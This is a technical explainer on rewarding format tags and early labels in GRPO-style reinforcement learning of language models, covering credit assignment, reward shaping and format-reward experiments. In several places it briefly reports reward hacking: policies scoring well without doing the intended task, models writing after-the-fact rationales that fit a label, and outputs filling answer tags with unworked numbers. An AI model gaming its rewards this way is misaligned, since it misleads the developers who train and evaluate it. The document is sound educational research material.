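# Rewarding a Checkable Label Before the Reasoning: Format and Label Tags as Early Signals in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

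## How language models are rewarded for reasoning, and what an early label adds

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer to a problem, a program or a person scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the goal is step-by-step reasoning, the score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Some developers also have the model write something short and checkable, such as a category, a verdict or a first guess, and reward it for getting that right. An *early label* is a checkable item that comes before the free-form reasoning. Rewarding it makes the score depend on the start of the output as well as the final answer.

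### Imitation and trial and error

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state and the next token as the action, with the reward arriving only when the output is complete. One complete output for a prompt is a *rollout*. Because the draws are random, one prompt yields many different rollouts, some better than others, and the training depends on that variety.

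A *chain of thought* is the free-form reasoning that a model writes in addition to its label or answer. It can be long. Zhang puts a typical output at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems.

The older way to teach such reasoning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect worked solutions, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the policy to imitate them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes SFT and reinforcement learning with a single formula. Both methods change the probabilities of the tokens in some text and multiply each token's change by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1, so every token in the collection becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning, the text comes from the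 model's own rollouts and the coefficient depends on the reward. It can be negative, which makes the tokens less likely.

### Verifiable rewards and the DeepSeek-R1 recipe

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant approach until about 2023, developers trained a second model on human preferences and used its ratings as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the same training objective but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), replaces the rating model with a check on the outcome. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual checks. A program can compare the answer with a known correct one, run generated code against tests, or check whether the output obeys a constraint such as a required format, returning 1 or 0 in each case.

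The historical starting point for most current work is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report in which DeepSeek described how it had trained a reasoning model this way. DeepSeek first skipped SFT altogether, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward was a plain sum, with equal weights:

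$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy reward} + \text{format reward}$$

The accuracy reward depended on the final answer, which a rule could check using a boxed number for mathematics or test cases for code. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek also chose not to use learned reward models for these tasks because it had observed reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the developers wanted.

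The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore brought back SFT for R1, using a few thousand conversational examples before reinforcement learning and a broader collection later. It also added a reward for the share of reasoning words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

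Those scores date from early 2025 and models have since far exceeded them, but the training method is still in use. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (August 2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a standard component of language-model training. Other teams also adopted the two-part reward. In *APO*, for example, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) used an accuracy reward plus a format reward, with an adjustable weight on the format reward, to train a model that reads both images and text.

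### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

DeepSeek's training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced a year earlier. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts (16 in the case of R1), and the checks give each of them a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each rollout, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

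$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is the number that multiplies the update. A positive advantage makes a rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The advantage depends on how the rollout compares with others on the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO usually runs with many samples per prompt.

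Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With 12 correct rollouts, the advantages are about +0.58 for correct ones and −1.73 for wrong ones. Mroueh derives the general rule that if $p$ is the share of correct rollouts, a correct one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer outcome, whether success or failure, therefore gets the stronger push. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

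When a reward has two parts, the algorithm computes advantages from their sum. For example, in a group of four rollouts under the R1 recipe, one might have the right answer and the right tags (reward 2), one only the right answer (1), one only the right tags (1), and one neither (0). Their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The rollout with missing tags and the one with a wrong answer have the same advantage, even though they failed in different ways.

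The outcome-reward version of GRPO also doesn't distinguish between the parts of a single rollout. *DeepSeekMath* sets the advantage of every token in an output to the same normalized reward. If a rollout of 5,000 tokens has an advantage of +1.73, that number multiplies the update for every token, including those in the step that solved the problem and those in a false start that the model later abandoned. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. Working out which tokens contributed to the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*, and Zhang's survey collects 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. Early labels face the same problem, because a label reward that developers simply add to the total also spreads over the whole rollout.

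### One comment in three layouts

Suppose a model moderates comments on a video site whose rules forbid open or implied threats. A user writes under a stranger's video: "Nice street. I walk past your door every evening." Expert reviewers have marked the comment as a violation. The model has to give a verdict and some reasoning, and developers can ask for either one first.

| Layout | The output, in order | What a program can check | When the model writes the checkable part |
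|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then label | "The comment mentions no harm, but it tells a stranger that the writer knows the address and will be nearby. That is an implied threat." Then: *violation* | The label, against the reviewers' verdict; the presence and order of the tags | At the end, with all the reasoning already on the page |
| Label, then reasoning | *Violation*. Then the same explanation | The same things | At the start, before any written reasoning |
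| Label, reasoning, final answer | *Violation*. Then the explanation. Then: *violation* | Both verdicts, each against the reviewers' verdict; the tags; whether the two verdicts agree | Once at the start and once at the end |

The program does not check the explanation itself in any row. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of moderation at Meta, points out that moderation has no "safety compiler" to give definite feedback on a chain of thought, as a compiler does on code.

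The reasoning-first order comes directly from the R1 template, and several moderation models trained by reinforcement learning use it. In the main template of Liu, Lu and colleagues, the model works through the steps of a policy and then prints a true-or-false field for each step and for the conclusion. *RSafe* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describe safety filters that also reason before giving a verdict, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for the format. The label is the final answer in this layout, so rewarding the label is the same as rewarding only the outcome.

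*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba safety filter that reverses the order by outputting a risk category as its first token, followed by an explanation only if the operator wants one. The probability of the first token serves as a confidence score. Because the category comes first, the explanation cannot change it. Alibaba trained the filter mainly with SFT, on examples that give a category and then a justification. The filter is therefore an example of label-first output, but it provides no evidence about the effect of rewarding a label.

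The clearest example of the three-part layout comes from another field, video question answering. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) had a model give a short answer, reason, then answer again, and rewarded both answers. A correct first answer earns 0.9, a correct final answer 1.1, and the right format 1. The model may also defer by writing a fixed phrase instead of a first answer, which earns 0.3 if the final answer is correct. A rollout with two correct answers earns 3.0, one that defers and then succeeds 2.4, and one that guesses wrong and then succeeds 2.1. When the final answer will be right anyway, guessing earns more on average than deferring only if the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. In use, the system skips the reasoning if the model gives its first answer a high enough probability.

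Liu, Lu and colleagues also tested a template with a "first decision", several sub-labels and a "last decision". The model fills in all of these fields after it has finished its chain of thought, so the "first decision" is not an early label, even though the template looks like the three-part layout.

### What the tag contains

The design involves both the order of the tags and their content. A tag may only mark structure. In the R1 recipe, for example, the program checks only that the tags are in the required places, so a response with nonsense inside them still earns the full format reward. How much such a reward achieves in practice is an empirical question.

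A tag may instead hold an intermediate property of the problem, which is true or false in its own right and helps the model reach the answer. *TaxonRL* (von Klinski and Schall, 2026) trained a model to decide whether two photographs show the same species of bird. Before answering, the model names the biological order, family and genus in separate tags, and a program compares these with taxonomic records. The structure counts for 0.4 of the total reward, the final answer for 0.3, and the share of correct intermediate tags for 0.3, so each of the three tags is worth 0.1. Each tag follows its own short analysis, so the labels come before the answer but not before the reasoning. For the comment about the street, a comparable tag might record whether the comment addresses a particular person.

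The tag may instead hold the answer itself, as with the first token of Alibaba's filter and the first answer in *VideoAuto-R1*. Rewarding such a tag means rewarding the model for solving the task before it has written any reasoning.

The same label can be the answer in one task and an intermediate property in another. If the system only has to name the broken rule, "threat" is the answer. If it has to choose between deleting the comment, warning the user and doing nothing, "threat" is an intermediate property that informs the choice. Both tasks check the tag by comparing it with a stored label, but a correct tag leaves much less to reason about when the label is the answer.

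Developers who reward an early label hope to give the model better feedback. *DeepSeekMath* had already raised the possibility that a reward at the end of an output may be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics. An early label lets developers check a few tokens near the start, and the result is clear and doesn't depend on the thousands of tokens that may follow. Developers also hope that a model that begins with the right category will carry fewer mistakes into its later steps. But a model that must commit to a label before it reasons may learn to guess from surface features and then write whatever explanation fits the guess. Liu, Lu and colleagues report something close to this even with the label at the end. As training went on, their models increasingly produced after-the-fact rationales that matched the correct label instead of reasoning from the content.

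## Theory: which tokens an early label reward can teach

Suppose the moderation model writes *violation* and then 300 tokens of explanation, and a program awards 1 point if the first word matches the reviewers' verdict. The explanation can't change the first word, so every explanation that could follow it earns the same label reward. On average, that reward can't teach the model to prefer one explanation over another. The policy gradient, the formula behind GRPO and most related algorithms, makes this argument exact and shows where it fails.

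### Why the label reward cancels on later tokens

Let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of a rollout, and let $s_t$ be the prompt plus all the tokens before $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives the next token the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. If $R$ is the total reward of a rollout and $J$ is its average over many rollouts, then the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest is

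$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the token's *score*, the direction of parameter change that makes the token $y_t$ more likely after the text $s_t$. Training multiplies each score by the reward $R$ and averages over rollouts. GRPO uses the advantage in place of $R$.

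Now split the total into a label reward $r_L$ and an answer reward $r_A$, and take a token that comes after the label. When the model draws that token, the label is already part of $s_t$, so $r_L$ is a fixed number. Averaging over the possible next tokens $y$ gives

$$r_L \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) \;=\; r_L\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) \;=\; r_L\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

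The first step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. The rest follows because the probabilities always sum to 1. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, points out that introductory courses usually reduce this identity to the remark that an action cannot affect past rewards. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, proves the identity line by line.

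Suppose the model follows the label with "because" 80% of the time and "since" 20% of the time. Each draw of "because" raises the model's internal rating of that word by 0.2, and each draw of "since" lowers that rating by 0.8. Over many rollouts, these changes average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so they still cancel when all are multiplied by the same label reward. They may not cancel under the answer reward, because one word may lead to correct answers more often, which gives the two changes different multipliers.

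*OPPO* (2026), which proposes a method for token-level credit, defines a token's ideal advantage as the change in expected reward that the token causes. For example, the model might have a 60% chance of getting the label right after the prompt alone. Writing the label moves that chance to 100% or 0%, where it stays for the rest of the output. The label reward can therefore teach the model only about the label and any tokens before it.

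This cancellation holds only on average. In any single rollout, the label reward still raises or lowers the probability of hundreds or thousands of later tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the part of a token's update that belongs to other tokens "aliased credit", and shows that in long outputs its variance can far exceed that of the token's own signal. Noise that averages to zero may still be harmful. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), studying a different source of noise in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, note that it need not cancel over a whole training run, because each update changes the model that produces the next rollouts.

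Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) argue in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when a task has several rewarded stages, GRPO mixes rewards already received with rewards still to come, which creates a bias that grows from stage to stage. This is true of the advantage estimate, because a token after a correct label gets credit for a reward it could not have affected. But every term in their bias formula depends only on text that precedes the token, so by the argument above, those terms average to zero in the update. They add noise but do not change the expected direction of training.

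### When the reasoning comes first

The proof fails if the label comes after the token, because the token may influence which label follows, so the label reward is not yet fixed when the model draws the token. OpenAI illustrates the asymmetry with a person who, each morning, either goes for a jog or goes to work early. Knowing what happened yesterday leaves today's odds at 50-50, but knowing that the person arrived at work early today means they didn't jog. Similarly, knowing that a rollout ended with the right label gives us information about the reasoning that led to it.

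So the order of the output decides how far back the reward reaches:

| Output order | What the label reward teaches, on average | What the answer reward teaches, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Label, then reasoning | The label | (No separate answer) |
| Reasoning, then label | The reasoning and the label | (The label is the answer) |
| Label, reasoning, answer | The label | The label, the reasoning and the answer |
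| Reasoning, label, more reasoning, answer | The first stretch of reasoning and the label | Everything |

The bird classifier of von Klinski and Schall belongs in the last row. A reward for the correct family trains the family analysis and the order tag before it, but not the later genus analysis. The first row implies that if a safety filter writes a verdict and then an explanation, and only the verdict earns reward, the reward gives the explanation no training signal on average. The explanation may still change during training, but only through side effects.

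### Indirect effects on the reasoning

The first of these two side effects arises because each later token depends on the label. Suppose that, for one prompt, the final answer is right 80% of the time after a correct label and 40% of the time after a wrong one. If training raises the share of correct labels from 50% to 70%, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 68%, even if the model reasons exactly as before from any given label. The answer reward then also trains the reasoning on more rollouts that start from the correct label.

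How much this helps depends entirely on the gap between the 80% and the 40%. If the model ignores its own label, the gap is zero and better labels don't improve the answers. The two rates also have to be compared on the same prompt. Across different prompts, correct labels and correct answers will occur together simply because some problems are easy.

The second side effect comes from shared weights. The same network produces the label and the explanation, so an update that makes *violation* more likely after the comment about the street also changes weights used to write the explanation. The update could improve how the network represents veiled threats in general, which would help the reasoning. It could also strengthen a link between *violation* and some surface feature, such as any mention of a door. We can't predict which will happen from the derivation, because it covers only the direct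 effect on each token's probability.

### One advantage for the whole rollout

Writing a label early does not by itself produce early feedback. A program could check the label after a few tokens, but GRPO adds up the rewards only after the rollout is complete, then gives every token the same advantage regardless of which part of the output earned the reward. If a developer put the label after the reasoning instead, and the same parts were still correct, the advantages would be identical.

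Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, distinguish updates that multiply each rollout as a whole by a single number from all other updates. Outcome-only GRPO always produces the first kind, and so does GRPO with a summed label reward, which only changes the numbers. The second kind requires token-level credit, meaning credit that varies within a rollout.

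Summing the rewards also makes the zero-gradient result only approximate, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards, which depends on the answers. For example, in a group of four, three rollouts might have total rewards of 1, 1 and 0, with one correct label among them, while the fourth begins with a correct label. The label contributes 0.71 to the fourth rollout's advantage if its answer is right and 1.15 if its answer is wrong, because a wrong answer brings the group's rewards closer together. The label's contribution is therefore not quite fixed when the model starts to reason, although the answer's own contribution still makes the total advantage higher for a right answer. The discrepancy is smaller in larger groups, where a single rollout has less influence on the standard deviation, and it disappears in GRPO variants that subtract the mean but don't divide.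 Clipping, which limits how far repeated updates on the same batch can move a token's probability, also makes the cancellation inexact.

### Four rollouts, three ways of giving credit

The simplest group that shows the differences has four rollouts, one for each combination of a right or wrong label and a right or wrong answer. A correct label earns a reward of 1, and so does a correct answer.

| Rollout | Label | Answer | Outcome-only: all tokens | Summed rewards: all tokens | Separate credit: label tokens | Separate credit: later tokens |
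|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | +1 | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| B | right | wrong | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C | wrong | right | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| D | wrong | wrong | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

With an outcome-only reward, training makes B's correct label less likely and C's wrong label more likely. These errors cancel out over the group, since correct labels receive +1 once and −1 once, as expected when labels and answers are unrelated. When the label does affect the answer, outcome-only reward teaches it in proportion to that effect, but with a lot of noise.

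Adding the rewards corrects the average advantage for the labels, since correct labels now receive +1.41 and 0, and wrong labels receive 0 and −1.41. But B and C now have zero advantage and drop out of the update, so it neither reinforces C's successful reasoning nor penalizes B's failed reasoning. Each advantage in the summed column is 0.71 times the label advantage plus 0.71 times the answer advantage. For the reasoning, the useful signal therefore shrinks by almost a third, and the label advantage adds noise of equal size.

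Equal weights are a special case. If the answer counts double, the totals are 3, 1, 2 and 0, and B's advantage becomes −0.45, so training again makes a correct label less likely. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, call this "cross-component credit misassignment" and define it as a case where the rollout's shared advantage and the part's own advantage have opposite signs.

Separate credit gives the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1 according to whether they are right, and the later tokens +1, −1, +1 and −1 according to whether the answers are right. Every number in both columns then has the desired sign.

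The label reward matters most when every answer is wrong. If the labels stay the same but the problem is so hard that all four answers are wrong, outcome-only advantages are zero for every rollout and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Summed rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model learns which label is right. But these advantages also apply to the reasoning, so two of the failed chains of thought become more likely and the other two less likely, regardless of their content. Separate credit would give the labels the same ±1 advantages and the reasoning zero.

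The weight of the label reward makes no difference in such a group. If a correct label earns only 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their spread shrinks by the same factor as the rewards, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. On the hardest prompts, the label alone therefore determines the advantages, even if a developer chose a small weight to keep it in the background. The same happens on the easiest prompts, where all the answers are right.

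The value of a signal from failed groups depends on how much correct work the failed rollouts contain. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 incorrect rollouts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. They also sampled 32 answers to each of 30 competition problems, then restarted the model from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts. On 8 of the 30 problems, all of the original answers had failed but at least one restart succeeded. For an idealized tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, they prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps under outcome-only reward, but only about linearly if correct beginnings are rewarded. A single early label would capture only a small part of that gain, because it rewards the first choice in the tree and doesn't make the rest of the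 search easier.

### Giving each reward to its own tokens

The classical remedy is *reward-to-go*, which credits each token only with rewards that arrive at or after it. In rollout B, the label tokens would get the label reward plus the answer reward, and the reasoning tokens would get only the answer reward. Siboni derives this form directly by writing each reward as a function of the text up to the point where the reward arrives, so past rewards never enter the formula. Reward-to-go has the same expected gradient as crediting every token with the total reward, but with less noise.

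Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplified, can use reward-to-go because it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward from any point in the text. A token's advantage is then roughly the reward that follows it minus the critic's prediction. The reward-to-go of tokens after an early label excludes the label reward only if the software credits that reward at the label. If the software instead adds up all the rewards at the end of the text, the reward-to-go of every later token includes the label reward, and the critic's prediction cancels it only if the critic has learned to recognize correct labels.

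With PPO, an early reward can also teach the label faster. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced PPO's usual way of computing advantages, which has a setting that reduces noise by limiting how far back a reward directly affects earlier tokens. At a setting of 0.99 per token, that horizon is about 100 tokens. The reward for a final answer 5,000 tokens after the label then affects the label almost entirely through the critic's predictions, which may be poor, while the label's own reward affects it immediately.

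Mishra and colleagues say that the critic doubles the memory and computation, which is why GRPO dropped it. But reward-to-go doesn't strictly require a critic. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps GRPO's group comparison, gives the tokens of each step the sum of the rewards from that step onward, and then normalizes those sums.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose changing only the normalization in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA. They observe that summing rewards before normalizing them loses information. In a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 yield the same advantages as 0 and 2, though the second pair differs by two achievements instead of one. So they normalize each reward within the group first, add the resulting advantages, and rescale them over the whole batch. This helps when one kind of success is rarer than the other. For example, if one of four rollouts has only a correct label, two have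 only a correct answer, and one has neither, summing first gives the three partial successes +0.58 each. Separate normalization gives +0.73 to the rollout with the correct label and +0.42 to each of the two with correct answers.

Even with separate normalization, all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage. In the four-rollout example, the advantages before rescaling are +2, 0, 0 and −2, so B and C still have zero advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues also mention a group of three in which every total is 1, because two rollouts earned one reward and the third earned the other. They expect their method to find non-zero advantages there. Each reward does give non-zero advantages on its own, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added. Separate normalization does restore most of the zero-gradient result, because the spread of the label rewards depends only on the labels and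 not on the reasoning. Only the rescaling over the batch reintroduces a little dependence on the reasoning.

Developers can separate the credit completely with a *mask*, which applies each reward's advantage only to its own stretch of text. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) developed this method for outputs with clearly marked blocks. They also noticed that the group average is not a fair standard for later blocks, because rollouts that share a prompt have different beginnings by the second block. They therefore compare each rollout only with those whose first block had the same outcome.

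Applied to early labels, this method would compare each rollout with others that have the same kind of label. Suppose four of eight rollouts have the right label and four the wrong one, and three answers are correct after a right label but only one after a wrong label. Half of all the answers are correct, so a correct answer gets +0.5 when compared with the whole group. When compared only with rollouts that have the same kind of label, it gets +0.25 after a right label and +0.75 after a wrong one. The reasoning that recovered from a bad start gets the most credit, which seems right. On 100 mathematics problems, Pavlenko and colleagues compared several such baselines with a reference computed from 32 fresh continuations of each solution, and their own baseline came closest. However, their model wrote a full solution first and then estimated its confidence in it, so the experiment doesn't test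 a short label written before the reasoning.

A strict mask has a drawback in either order. When the label comes first, the mask stops the label reward from adding noise to the reasoning's training signal, but it also stops the answer reward from training the label. This does little harm if the label is simply true or false. It matters if the model can choose among several acceptable openings, as in *VideoAuto-R1*, where it can defer instead of guessing, because the final answer is then the main evidence of which opening was better. When the reasoning comes first, confining the label reward to the label is much worse, because that reward can then no longer train the reasoning that led to the label.

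Two methods from late 2026 therefore spread each reward unevenly instead of masking it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, run the finished output through the model again with and without the information that a given check relies on, such as a reference answer or an error message. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get a larger share of that reward's advantage, while every token keeps a minimum share. For a 7-billion-parameter model that writes database queries, average accuracy over six tests was 70.9% with GRPO, 71.6% with separate normalization and 73.2% with this method. Li and colleagues give each value in a structured output its own advantage, and use the model's attention from that value back to earlier sentences to decide which reasoning should share it. Their method raised the share of fully correct results by 6 points over GRPO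 on a task that tracks what a user wants over a dialogue. Both experiments show that the placement of credit affects results, but neither tests an early label, because the reasoning comes before the parts that the program checks.

The crudest option is to multiply the advantage of the label tokens by a constant, which makes the model learn the label faster. This does not change the noise on the reasoning tokens, and if the advantage comes from a summed reward, it also amplifies the noise that the answer reward adds to the label tokens.

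### How length shrinks the label's share

A label has less influence on the update because it is short. The standard formula averages the contributions of all the tokens in a rollout, so a 5-token label has 1% of the weight in a 500-token output and 0.1% in a 5,000-token output. Multiplying the label's advantage by 10 would raise its share in the shorter output to about 9%. Pavlenko and colleagues instead average within each block, so a short block counts as much as a long one. In the 500-token output, each label token would then weigh 99 times as much as each of the other 495 tokens.

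These shares exaggerate the weakness, since a token's contribution also depends on how uncertain the model was. Drawing a word that the model gave a probability of 99% barely changes anything, and long reasoning contains many such words. The push on a token's own rating is about 50 times as strong for a label on which the model is split 50-50. So a label with 1% of the weight can account for well over 1% of the learning, at least until the model becomes confident in its labels.

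Dividing by length creates another exception to the zero-gradient result, because the length of the output isn't settled when the model writes the label. After a correct label, the positive label advantage is stronger per token if the output turns out short, so the average push favors short continuations. After a wrong label, the negative advantage is weaker per token if the output is long, so the push favors long ones. To the extent that the model can tell its correct labels from its wrong ones, a label reward can therefore teach it to write less after correct labels and more after wrong ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Some implementations, including those of Liu, Yu and colleagues and of Zhai and colleagues, divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead. This makes the effect much smaller because one rollout changes the total only slightly.

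### When a label bonus changes the goal

The label reward could also change what the best possible model would do, which is a separate question from which tokens it trains. Developers have long known that extra rewards can do this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

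Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$, the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state, and pay the agent the difference whenever it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, which is usually 1 for language models. Such *potential-based shaping* never changes which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the intermediate potentials cancel when the shaping rewards are summed, which leaves only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. For tasks that end after finitely many steps, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds the condition that the potential must be zero at the end. Every rollout for a prompt then receives the same extra amount,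 $-\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy.

To reward an early label this way, one could set the potential to 1 for every unfinished output that begins with a correct label, and to 0 for everything else, including all finished outputs. The model would gain 1 point when it writes the correct label and lose that point when it finishes. An ordinary label bonus omits this deduction, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without the potential form can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. A label earns its bonus only once, so the model can't collect it repeatedly as the soccer agent does. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change which sequences of actions earn the most reward.

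Suppose a model can either commit to a verdict at the start or write "unsure". If it commits, the verdict is right 60% of the time and the final answer 70% of the time, because the model tends to keep a wrong first verdict. If it writes "unsure", it gets no label reward, but its final answer is right 90% of the time. A reward for the final answer alone therefore favors "unsure". Adding a bonus of $b$ for a correct first verdict raises the average reward for committing to $0.7 + 0.6b$, while "unsure" stays at 0.9. Any bonus above one third then gives the less accurate policy the higher reward. Subtracting the bonus later returns the average for committing to 0.7, so "unsure" again has the higher reward.

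The two rewards don't conflict if the model can always get both the label and the answer right, because the same policy then maximizes both. They can conflict on problems that need reasoning before anyone could label them reliably, which are also the problems for which developers use chains of thought.

The safe form leaves the goal unchanged but can save training time. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several algorithms it amounts to starting the learner with better initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. GRPO with summed rewards gets no such benefit. The point gained at the label and the point lost at the end cancel in the total before the algorithm computes any advantage, so training proceeds as if the label reward didn't exist. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026)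 carries out this sum for a potential that scores the quality of the reasoning, and finds that only the score of the finished response remains. If that score isn't zero, it is an ordinary bonus again, and the potential form alone no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. A label reward added to the total in GRPO can therefore affect training only by changing the objective.

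## Experiments on rewarding the format

A format reward takes little computation and needs no stored label, because the program only compares the output with a pattern. The pattern may be a pair of tags around the reasoning, a box around the final answer, or a whole data structure with required fields. Although such a reward normally ignores the content, it led to large gains in accuracy in some experiments and to a collapse in others.

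### How a format reward runs out

Because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, a format reward loses its signal as the model learns the format. Suppose each of 8 rollouts has the same independent chance of following the format. If that chance is 44%, all 8 comply in about one group in 700, so almost every group contains a difference in reward. At 97% compliance, all 8 comply in 78% of groups, and at 99.8%, in 98%. The reward still strongly corrects rare lapses. If 7 of 8 rollouts comply, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

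If developers add the format reward to an accuracy reward, it raises every total by the same constant once all the responses in a group follow the format. Subtracting the group mean removes that constant, and the spread of the totals is unchanged, so the model trains on its answers exactly as it would with outcome-only reward. If format is the only reward, learning more or less stops once all the responses comply, and the model may be left with a bad policy.

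### Rewarding only the format

A small open test shows how bad that policy can be. One experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with 8 rollouts per problem. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer inside tags. The three runs differed only in the reward. Accuracy here is the share of outputs whose last number was correct.

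| Reward | Outputs with the tags, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Right answer only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both (weights 0.3 and 0.7) | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

The experimenter attributed the collapse in the first run to saturation, arguing that once every output had the tags, no signal remained to protect accuracy. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because accuracy had already dropped to 6.0% after 20 steps, while compliance was still climbing to 96.8%. Saturation can explain why accuracy never recovered, but most of the drop came earlier, when the format reward was still producing large advantages. Those advantages applied to every token of a compliant output, including any bad arithmetic. A model can also fill the tags with a number it has not worked out, which is an easy way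 to finish within the 512-token limit. The experimenter logged only rewards, format and accuracy, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The test shows that a format reward is not always harmless. But it used one very small model, one random seed and 50 evaluation problems, so it can't establish how often such a collapse occurs or whether larger models are at risk. The side effects also changed with model size. When the experimenter rewarded only right answers in a model three times as large, use of the tags rose from 23.0% to 39.8% instead of collapsing.

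In the third run, which is closer to normal practice, accuracy ended about the same as without the format reward, and most outputs had usable tags.

### When a reward for boxes raised accuracy

The best-known result in the other direction comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, with several rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Their format reward paid 1 point for any response with at least one non-empty answer box, whatever was in it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy started at 49.4% and changed as follows over 300 training steps:

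| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answer box present | 13.8 |

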